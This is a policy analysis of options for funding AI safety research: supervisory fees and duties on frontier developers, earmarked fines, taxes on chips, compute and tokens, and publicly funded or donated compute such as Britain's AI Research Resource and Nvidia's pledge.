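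None of the three laws requires a developer to publish how it divides its compute or to spend any of it on safety research. The EU code comes closest, since it calls for developers to give evaluators adequate resources. But those evaluators test particular models before release, which is much narrower than researching how to make future models safe.

### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that would add federal duties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

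- The MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or how much of an input, such as compute, goes into frontier development.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, which are licensed private auditors, and set no binding federal safety standards.

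Hashim and colleagues do not mention a charge on developers or a research fund in any of the bills. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but they do not mention a charge or fund either. Summaries often leave out minor funding clauses, but sponsors would probably advertise a change as large as a levy for safety research.

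The clearest federal funding clause is in an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models. Roll Call reports that CAISI could also keep any licensing fees paid by auditors, who would presumably pass some of the cost on to developers. CAISI's work would include guidelines on interpretability and resistance to attack, according to a summary by the office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the draft's two sponsors. Some of the money could therefore support work close to safety research, but the $100 million a year would come from taxpayers, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

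The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Developers would fund these safety checks directly rather than through a government budget. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### New York's charge for supervision

Of the three state and EU laws, only the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges developers. The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the law among the large developers. A developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. New York's universities and its public research computing consortium, Empire AI, are exempt from the whole law.

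The money can pay only for supervision. The law allows the department to recover its operating expenses for administering the act, "including all direct and indirect costs". A study of how to check a developer's risk framework might qualify, but a grant to an interpretability lab almost certainly would not. The sums would probably be small. If the new office cost $10 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would owe $2 million, about the cost of renting 114 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each.

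Paying for supervision is still worthwhile. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would miss many deadlines, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's budget. A fee that grew with the number of models to test would help CAISI keep up.

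Lawmakers can't easily fund research through a supervisory fee, because the charge may legally count as a tax, which is harder to pass. Under California's constitution, a regulatory charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of regulation is generally a tax and needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. EU tax measures normally need the agreement of every member state.

### The fee in the EU's Digital Services Act

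The EU already runs a larger fee of this type under its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and charges them for doing so. It calculates the fee in three steps:

1. It estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year. The first estimate, for 2024, was about €45 million.
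2. It divides the cost among the services, largely according to how many users each one has in the EU.
3. It limits each provider's total to 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. Other providers cover what the limit leaves unpaid.

Meta and TikTok challenged the first year's fees in court. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had many users, which left the others to pay more. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the two companies' fee decisions, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions. The court held that a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and member states can block.

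The court kept the fees in effect while the Commission corrected the mistake, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so the companies did not get an immediate refund. The Commission called the problem procedural and said it would adopt a delegated act and then issue new fee decisions. The rulings did not overturn the principle of charging platforms for their own supervision.

New York could run into a similar dispute. The RAISE Act requires the department to charge developers "in pro rata shares", but the clause does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Bills based on revenue, number of users or training compute would be very different. A company with a large consumer app would prefer a fee based on compute, while a company that trains big models for a few business customers would prefer one based on users. The department should settle the formula in a formal regulation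 before it sends the first invoice.

The income limit would be a worse problem for AI than it is for social media. A young frontier developer can spend more on chips than it earns from customers, and under the EU formula it would then pay nothing. Even profitable companies would not pay much, since raising €50 million at 0.05 percent of net income would require a combined net income of €100 billion. An AI fee meant to fund research should have a limit based on revenue or spending, or a minimum payment in loss-making years.

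### Earmarked fines

Lawmakers could also direct fines to safety research. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set maximum fines but do not reserve the money for research, and European Commission fines normally go into the EU's general budget. A provision earmarking fines for research would be simple to draft, and it would be popular because the companies that broke the rules would pay.

Fines under the state laws would raise very little. Raising $100 million would take 100 violations at SB 53's maximum fine, or 34 by one company under the RAISE Act. Other laws and proposals allow far larger fines. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion for one serious breach.

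Income from fines would be irregular whatever the maximum fine. A fine that deters violations raises nothing, so the fund would receive the most money when the law was failing to deter them. A lab can't hire researchers for three years on income that depends on future violations. The regulator might also face pressure to seek large settlements to keep the research going.

An endowment solves part of this problem. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP and the drilling company Transocean agreed in criminal settlements to give the US National Academy of Sciences $500 million for research and education on the Gulf of Mexico. The academy is spending the money over 30 years. AI safety researchers could spend a similar windfall over a shorter period, but nobody could plan for it.

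### A duty to fund research

A law could instead require each covered developer to spend a certain amount on safety research outside the company. Brazil similarly requires companies that operate highly productive oil fields to spend 1 percent of the gross revenue from those fields on research and development, and some of that money goes to universities.

Such a duty would avoid the legal limits on what a supervisory fee can pay for, and it would keep the money out of a government budget, where it might later be diverted. The money could also pay for salaries and outside labs, which a required share of the company's own compute does not. Someone would still have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies could relabel other work as safety research as easily as under a legal minimum for compute.

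Independence is harder to protect, because a developer that chose the recipients could favour researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it. The July FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. A safety lab that depended on one developer's grants would have a similar conflict if it later had to judge that developer's models. Developers could avoid this by paying into a common fund whose board they did not control, though the duty would then look much like a fee.

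### Why a compute line is an unstable source of revenue

All of these charges depend on who is above the threshold, and better algorithms are moving capable models below it. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, counting reinforcement learning. Many took "considerably less", according to the announcement, which backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's Shortform*.

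A fee for each model above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's releases, despite the company's heavy spending on compute. It would also encourage companies to stay just below the threshold. If the fee were $14 million per model, a developer planning a run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid it by cutting the run by about 1 percent, which would hardly affect the model.

A fee charged per company is harder to avoid than one charged per model. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, one model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, even if it later trains only smaller ones. Anthropic probably still qualifies. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that a statement about most Claude models is consistent with the largest ones having used more than 10^26 operations. The companies most likely to avoid the fee are newcomers that start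 with efficient methods and never need a training run that large.

If algorithms improved fivefold a year, as in the SB 27 example, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2 × 10^25 after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two to keep covering equally capable models. Companies are also buying more chips, which pushes some of their models back above the threshold. The number of models subject to a fee therefore depends on two fast, opposing trends, and a finance ministry would struggle to forecast it even a year ahead.

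Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the reporting threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had recommended this level since June, having earlier supported SB 53's 10^26 as a starting point. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains models more efficiently. If algorithms become five times more efficient each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 17 months of improvement.

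How easily a regulator can change the threshold therefore matters as much as where it starts. The European Commission can change the EU threshold and can also designate particular models below it. New York's new office can only recommend changes to the legislature, in annual reports that begin in 2028. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have required the regulator to consider better algorithms when reviewing the threshold, but would have allowed it only to raise the threshold. To keep covering equally capable models as algorithms improve, the regulator would need to lower it.

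Pretraining loss might track a model's ability better than compute does. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it falls when algorithms improve even if compute stays the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Loss would also be a strange basis for a fee, because a company would pay more for being better at research, whatever its size or income.

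### Revenue and spending tests

Money is a steadier basis for a charge than FLOP. It also appears in accounts that auditors already check. The American proposals use it mainly to exempt small companies. For example, the July FRONTIER Act combines its line of 10^26 FLOP with two financial tests, both measured over the previous 36 months:

| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
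| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by Capitol Releases, argued that tying coverage to heavy investment in AI would spare startups and focus on the few companies with the most powerful models. But a company is covered only if it passes both a spending test and a revenue test. A lab that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and kept it for internal use would have no revenue, so it would not count as large. A spending test alone would cover such a lab, which might be among the most dangerous.

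SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all count a developer's revenue together with its affiliates'. That works well for deciding whether a conglomerate like Google can afford to comply, but a fee proportional to the total would mostly tax its advertising revenue. A fee on the AI division's revenue alone would be fairer, though the parent company could lower it by moving income to other divisions.

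Spending on AI development is the best of these bases for a research fee. Better algorithms do not reduce it unless companies decide to spend less, and it includes experiments and staff as well as the final training run. With a 0.5 percent fee, a company that spent $40 billion a year would pay $200 million, twice the annual sum that the Great American AI Act draft would authorise for CAISI. To avoid a jump in the fee at the threshold, the government could charge only for spending above it. With a threshold of $1 billion, a company that spent $1.1 billion would then owe $500,000 instead of $5.5 million.

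The averaging period needs care because the industry is growing quickly. A company with steady spending reaches a threshold of $10 billion over 36 months by spending about $3.3 billion a year. A company whose spending quadruples every year reaches it only when it spends about $7.6 billion in the latest year. A 12-month test, like the one in SB 27, would cover fast-growing companies sooner.

Lawmakers would also have to change the definition of AI development spending before basing a fee on it. The July FRONTIER Act's definition includes security and evaluation as well as training. That does little harm when the total is used only to measure a company's size, but a fee on the same total would make a company pay more for hiring another safety evaluator. The government could exempt audited safety spending from the total, or deduct grants to independent safety researchers from the fee.

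## Taxes on chips, compute and tokens

A tax on chips, computing time or AI output applies to whoever buys or sells them. Unlike a fee on AI developers, it doesn't need a legal test for who counts as a developer, and it can raise money from companies far below any threshold. These taxes got much more attention in 2026, mainly as a response to job losses. By June the economist Anton Korinek was saying that the idea had become "much more mainstream in the last three months" (Albrecht, 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). Few people in the debate want the taxes to fund safety research, which calls for a lower tax than most supporters have in mind.

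### What governments could tax

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes taxes on owning compute from taxes on using it. It treats a tax on the stock of chips and data centres as a tax on capital, since a chip is a machine that businesses buy to produce something else. The owner pays whether or not the chip is in use. A one-off tax on chip sales has a similar effect, but it also gives companies a reason to keep old chips longer.

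A tax on use depends on how much work the chips do. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only to final consumers, such as chatbot subscribers, and exempt businesses. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider a broader version covering all purchases of computing time. A customer renting chips would pay a percentage of the bill in tax, which the data-centre operator would pass to the government.

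A tax on compute rental would cover training as well as inference, but a company could avoid it by building its own data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay on most of their compute, which they rent, while Google would pay nothing on chips it owns and uses itself. The government could close this gap by taxing internal use too, but because there is no bill for internal use, the tax would have to be a fixed sum per chip-hour. At a rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a charge of 2 cents would equal a 1 percent tax.

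Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should design a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens. The tax would go to the customer's country, even if the data centre is elsewhere. Sales to businesses would be exempt, as would AI companies with little revenue.

| Tax base | Who owes the tax | What it discourages | What it misses |
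| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock of chips and data centres | The owner, or the buyer if the tax applies at sale | Buying chips for any purpose | Chips installed abroad |
| Computing time | The customer renting the chips | Training, experiments and inference | A company's own data centres, unless internal use counts |
| Tokens | The AI company selling them | Using AI products | Training, internal use and exempt business customers |

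A token tax therefore doesn't cover the training of stronger models, which is what worries many safety researchers most. A badly designed one could even encourage it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argued that a fixed tax on each request would push companies towards the most powerful models, because every request would have to be valuable enough to cover the tax. A percentage surcharge like the one Irwin and colleagues propose avoids this problem but still leaves training untaxed. Mowshowitz preferred taxing training runs, at a rate that rises with their size. He also suggested taxing chips, which would give the government a way to track them.

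Tokens are also hard to count. Only the AI company sees the whole process, and it could hide some of the model's reasoning or swap in a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud companies check the count in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount that reflects average use of that type of model.
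3. As a last resort, outside auditors inspect how the model generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the technical problems in the first two stages are unsolved, so for now auditors would need the intrusive inspection. A company that runs an open model on its own chips has no cloud provider to check it. To find such companies, they suggest looking into an international registry of advanced chips, but a government with such a registry could simply tax the chips.

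They still prefer tokens to FLOP as a tax base. If a model needs half as many operations to produce the same 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax falls by half, although the text is worth as much as before. A fixed charge per token would stay the same. But their own surcharge is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if the company passed the savings on to its customers.

### Replacing revenue, slowing AI and paying for research

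Most of the economic literature is about replacing lost tax revenue. Governments depend heavily on taxing wages, and that income could shrink if AI replaces workers. Korinek and Lockwood derive a limit on what labour taxes can raise:

maximum labour-tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to their after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40 to 80 percent, the limit falls from 46 to 18 percent of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood would first replace the missing revenue with consumption taxes. They would tax compute mainly in a later stage, when AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

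Other supporters want to slow AI down. Albrecht quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, calling a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". A low rate would barely slow it. If a 1 percent tax led a company to buy 1 percent less compute, and its compute was quadrupling every year, the tax would delay the company by less than three days.

A tax to pay for safety research can have a low rate, because the sums are modest by the standards of public finance. It should also change behaviour as little as possible to keep revenue steady, whereas a tax high enough to slow AI would shrink its own base. Exempting businesses makes sense for a general consumption tax, but it would exclude most of the compute that frontier developers use for research.

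### How few proposals mention safety research

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. The aims in its summary include making companies pay their fair share, covering the costs that data centres impose on communities, and discouraging layoffs, but not funding safety research.

The main political proposals of 2026 would spend the money elsewhere:

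- A bill to tax tokens would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
- Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-off tax, payable in shares, on large AI companies. It would set up a public investment fund to pay dividends and support housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).
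- Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology companies for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage, according to Faivre and Cen.

Faivre and Cen suggest spending tax revenue on AI oversight, including audits and evaluation tools. This is closer to safety research but, like the supervisory fees in New York and the EU, it would mostly pay for checking existing models. *Taxing AI to serve public good*, an opinion article in The Asset, lists safety research among possible uses of the revenue, along with grid upgrades and worker training.

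The economist Charles Jones makes the connection more directly, suggesting that a tax on GPUs could fund safety research, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. In slides for the International Monetary Fund, Jones argues that AI companies are racing each other and do not take into account the full risk they impose on everyone else. A GPU tax would make them pay something towards that risk, and the research could reduce it. But Jones raises the tax only as a question at the end of his slides, and does not propose a rate, define the taxable chips or say how the money would be distributed.

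### What a 1 percent tax would raise

If chip sales were $300 billion a year, a round figure used for illustration, a 1 percent tax would raise $3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour each, a full year of computing time on them would be worth $210 billion to $280 billion, so a 1 percent tax on computing time would raise $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion. Charging both taxes would tax the same machines twice.

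A token tax that exempts businesses would need a much higher rate. If AI companies sold $100 billion of services a year and consumers bought 30 percent of them, a 1 percent tax would raise only $300 million. Raising $3 billion would take a 10 percent rate, which Irwin and colleagues use as an example.

Three billion dollars would be a very large sum for safety research as it exists today. It is at least 300 times what CAISI received in the 2026 US budget, which Faivre and Cen put at up to $10 million. But it is small compared with a national budget, and only about a hundredth of what Jones considers the minimum worth spending on AI risk. Albrecht quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant impact, which is a good argument against relying on one to replace payroll taxes.

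Higher rates raise more but do disproportionately more damage. A tax stops some purchases that would have been worth making, and economists call the lost value deadweight loss. It is roughly ½ × e × r² × the tax base, where r is the tax rate and e is the percentage fall in purchases for each 1 percent rise in price. With e = 1 and the full tax passed on to buyers, the $300 billion example works out as follows:

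| Tax rate | Fall in chip purchases | Revenue | Deadweight loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | $2.97 billion | $15 million |
| 10% | 10% | $27 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | 20% | $48 billion | $6 billion |

Albrecht argues against compute taxes because the economic loss from a tax rises with the square of its rate, and a narrow base needs a high rate to raise substantial revenue. But by the same formula, a 1 percent tax loses only half a cent of value for each dollar raised. The estimate leaves out wider effects, such as inventions that never happen because compute costs more, and any benefit from slower AI development.

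### Whether dearer compute makes AI safer

The tax could also affect safety directly, by changing how much compute developers buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer divides its compute between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A disaster would hurt all the developers. The model uses two equations:

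p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and p is the resulting performance. s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the compute is, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more of it. The crucial parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

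Suppose a higher price makes every developer cut both kinds of compute to a fraction c of what they were. This multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). Less safety compute lowers the odds, but weaker systems are easier to keep safe. The second effect is larger, making a safe outcome more likely, if and only if θ > α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same condition when they let identical developers choose their best strategies.

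When this condition holds, developers may use less compute for safety and still be safer, because their systems are less powerful. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If a developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster halves both kinds of compute, its chance rises to about 93 percent when θ = 2 but falls to about 88 percent when θ = 0.5.

Making compute more expensive reduces safety when safety and performance go together. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe as well as capable. Higher prices would instead improve safety for AI systems that became much harder to test or control as they grew stronger. It is unclear where frontier AI falls, and Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for it. They checked their results by solving many numerical examples, which is weaker than a general proof.

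The model does not include how the government spends the revenue. If the money paid for public research that made every developer's safety work more productive, A would rise. With θ = 0.5, cutting compute by 1 percent lowers the odds of safety by only about 0.25 percent. Research that raised A by the same percentage would offset this, as long as developers did not respond by doing less safety work themselves.

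Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising one developer's compute. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. A government should therefore be wary of returning the tax revenue to a single developer as cheap compute, even if that developer promises to be safe.

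### Tax credits and penalties

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose adapting the tax credits that companies already receive for research and development. Companies would get credits for safety research, and customers would get credits for buying safe AI products. Companies that did not comply would face rising tax penalties, which would fund public safety research.

A tax credit can cost the government more than the extra research it produces. Suppose a company would spend $90 million on safety research without a credit, and a 20 percent credit leads it to spend $100 million. If the credit applies to all $100 million, the government gives up $20 million in tax to get $10 million of extra research. If it applies only to the increase, the government gives up $2 million. An unprofitable company that owes no tax would benefit only if the credit were payable in cash.

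The company would choose what to research, and someone would again have to decide what counts as safety research. The company would gain 20 cents for every dollar of capability research it relabelled as safety research. Public research would depend on penalties, which, like earmarked fines, raise the least money when companies behave well.

Credits and a chip tax could still work together. The $3 billion from a 1 percent tax would cover a 20 percent credit on $15 billion of company research. It could instead fund researchers outside the companies, who may owe no tax for a credit to reduce.

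### The case against taxing compute

Albrecht's main objection comes from a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Roughly, it holds that governments should tax what people consume, not the inputs businesses use to produce it. Taxing an input makes production less efficient, so there is less to share out. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and medical imaging, and taxing it would raise costs in all of them. Korinek and Lockwood rely on the same theorem when they advise against taxing businesses' use of compute.

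However, their analysis is about raising revenue and explicitly excludes taxes that correct for harms to others, including existential risks. If training a frontier model endangers people outside the company, taxing that training could make the economy more efficient. But this defence covers only the chips that frontier developers use, which are probably less than half of the total. A hospital analysing scans creates no comparable danger, and the best defence of taxing it is that the tax is small, adding less than 3 cents to the late-November rental price of $2.95 an hour.

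Users might not pay even that during a shortage. When every available chip sells out, buyers are already paying as much as they are willing to, so much of the tax would come out of the seller's profit. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxing a chip maker's monopoly profits is an efficient way to raise money. A sales tax is a crude way to tax those profits, and buyers would bear more of it once supply caught up.

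Albrecht adds that compute may benefit people who don't pay for it, for example when experience in making chips lowers their price for everyone. That could justify a subsidy, though he doubts that governments know enough to design one. A uniform chip tax applies equally to compute that brings these benefits and compute that creates dangers, which is another reason to keep the rate low.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that higher costs would slow productivity growth and discourage small firms from adopting AI. It also disputes the need for new revenue, calculating that labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. It has never fallen that fast. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* criticises overconfident predictions about the effects of AI. Michel,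 in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, rejects the claim that the tax code favours machines over workers, because companies can deduct wages immediately too. These are useful arguments against a tax meant to protect workers or replace payroll revenue, but the case for funding safety research does not depend on job losses.

Deciding which chips to tax is a more practical problem. Albrecht asks whether the tax should cover chips that render video games, or those in laptops and phones. A sales tax could apply only to data-centre chips above a set performance level, much as US export controls already single out advanced chips. The government would have to keep updating that level, as with reporting thresholds. Albrecht and ITIF also warn that data centres would move abroad, although a 1 percent tax gives companies much less reason to move than a high one.

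Even if these replies are right, general taxation is probably a more efficient way to fund safety research than a chip tax, because a broad tax can raise $3 billion with less distortion. The advantage of a chip tax is political. Companies that profit from AI would help pay for its risks, and researchers would not have to compete for money in every annual budget. Faivre and Cen also point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need a larger majority in the Senate.

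### Reserving the money for research

A chip tax pays for safety research only if the law reserves the money for it. Faivre and Cen warn that the revenue can otherwise go to unrelated spending. Such earmarks are common. US fuel taxes pay for highways, and in 2016 California raised its tobacco taxes and used part of the revenue for prevention programmes in schools. But the government cannot easily move earmarked money when needs change.

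An earmark also does not guarantee that total funding will rise. If the tax provided $300 million for safety research and Congress cut existing grants by $200 million, researchers would gain only $100 million. The law could require existing funding to stay at its current level, though a later Congress could remove that requirement.

Revenue from a chip tax would depend on chip sales, which need not match the amount of money safety researchers can use well. A sudden $3 billion a year could fund a lot of poor research, and a later slump in sales could force good labs to close. The research fund would also grow whenever companies bought more chips, which might make the people who depend on it reluctant to support limits on AI development.

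A fixed ceiling on research funding would reduce all three problems. Congress could give the first $500 million in revenue each year to safety research and the rest to the general budget, then raise the ceiling as the field grew. Chip sales could then fall from $300 billion to $50 billion before the research budget lost any money.

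## Compute given to researchers outside the companies

Outside researchers can get more compute without a chip tax if a government buys a supercomputer out of general revenue and lends it out, or if a company donates chip time. Britain has tried the government route since 2023, and in October 2026 Nvidia promised the country donated chip time.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives free supercomputer time to researchers and companies in the UK. Its main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call for applications from UKRI, the national research funder. Each chip is roughly one H100-equivalent, so the machine could provide about 48 million GPU-hours in a year of full use. OpenAI had about 300 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI at the end of 2025.

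AIRR's other machine is at Cambridge. Until October 2026 AIRR offered time on Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs. It now offers time on Zenith, which Cambridge built with AMD and Dell. The government expects to have invested over £350 million in Isambard-AI and Zenith by 2030. It has also promised £1 billion to expand the country's public compute twenty-fold.

The University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get time on Isambard-AI:

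| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Length | Equivalent in chips running non-stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months | 9 |
| AI Open Access | Projects that fit the government's AI for Science priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |

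For the Gateway route, officials give each application a light review and sort it into one of three tiers. They award computing time to the top tier first, favouring people who have never used AIRR, and then give any remaining time to the middle tier. If there isn't enough time for everyone in a tier, they choose partly at random. For a larger route called Innovator, UKRI has tried distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Innovator projects must prove themselves in their first month before they get the rest of their hours, unless they have already done so on a smaller award.

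None of these routes pays salaries. Subsidy rules also require many applicants outside universities to contribute their own money. For example, the granted compute can cover at most 70 percent of the eligible costs of a small organisation's industrial research project. If UKRI valued 10,000 GPU-hours at $20,000, the organisation would have to find at least another $8,600, a modest sum that a new safety nonprofit may still not have.

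### Safety's place in AIRR

Safety was one of the original reasons for building Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, part of a grant that began in October 2023, commits the university to supporting "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". The government also promised its own AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to Isambard-AI. Draft access principles in *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop*, a set of slides from April 2024, still listed AI safety among the main research uses.

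The later calls for large projects have other priorities. The Open Access call has a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, according to the government's *AI open access call*. That is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven discovery as priorities. A separate call for university and public-sector researchers, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, favours fundamental AI research, biology, materials and defence. A safety researcher might qualify under fundamental AI research, but would be competing with researchers in fields such as robotics.

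The Gateway route is more open to safety research. Its suggested topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and algorithms that can explain their decisions. Safety researchers can therefore apply fairly easily for the equivalent of five chips for three months, but getting hundreds of chips is much harder.

Neither UKRI nor the government appears to have published how much AIRR time has gone to safety research. They could do so more easily than a company, because applicants have already told UKRI what each project is for and the machines record the hours. Reserving a share for safety research would be easy for the same reason. Five percent of Isambard-AI would be about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 240 full Gateway awards.

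### Nvidia's $250 million pledge

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million of compute a year for five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that most of it will go to the wider research community. The rest is for Imperial College London and two new laboratories: BOLD, led by Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London.

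At $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million buys 25 million GPU-hours, or about 2,850 H100s running all year. At the median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October, it buys 14 million, or about 1,600 chips. Nvidia's pledge is worth between a third and a half of Isambard-AI. That is a large increase for safety researchers in British universities, but a small amount for a frontier developer. If Anthropic's 6 percent safety share is worth about $23 million a week, as estimated earlier, Anthropic spends as much on safety in just over two weeks as Nvidia contributes in a year.

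Nvidia's pledge is clearer than OpenAI's was because it gives an amount for each year. But Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not yet chosen the cloud companies that will supply the compute, the technical design or the commercial terms, and has not disclosed how much each laboratory will get. The price per GPU-hour matters most. If Nvidia values the chip time at advertised rates, researchers will get less of it than a large customer could buy for $50 million at a negotiated discount.

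It is also unclear how much of the work will be safety research. BOLD develops AI systems that learn, adapt and work alongside people, and SOFAIR looks for new open-source architectures. Both could make AI safer, but under Dean and Larsen's rule for mixed projects, most of this work would count as capability research. Nvidia has restricted use of the compute to research on the safety and security of agents, so the amount of safety research depends largely on who approves the projects and how strict they are.

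Researchers will get no cash from the pledge. This is less of a problem for BOLD and SOFAIR, because the government promised them up to £60 million over six years in June. A university group without such funding might win a large block of chip time but be unable to pay anyone to use it. The UK-led Alignment Project, which offers grants as well as compute, could provide some of the missing money.

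### The United States and Canada

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, under the executive order that also created the first reporting threshold. The order is no longer in force, but the National Science Foundation kept the pilot going with time on government supercomputers and donations from companies, including $30 million of technology from Nvidia. The pilot's first call for projects gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but NAIRR has no permanent quota for safety research.

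The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has had far less money than the $2.6 billion over six years that a federal task force proposed in 2023. In 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme. That money would pay more for staff and coordination than for chips. The CREATE AI Act, introduced in Congress in 2023 and again in 2025, would make NAIRR permanent in law, but it does not appear to have passed.

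CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has not been built. SB 53, the state's transparency law, provides for a consortium to design the cluster, preferably at the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The cluster is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". That purpose is broad enough to include safety research along with many other kinds of work, and the law reserves no share of the cluster for safety research.

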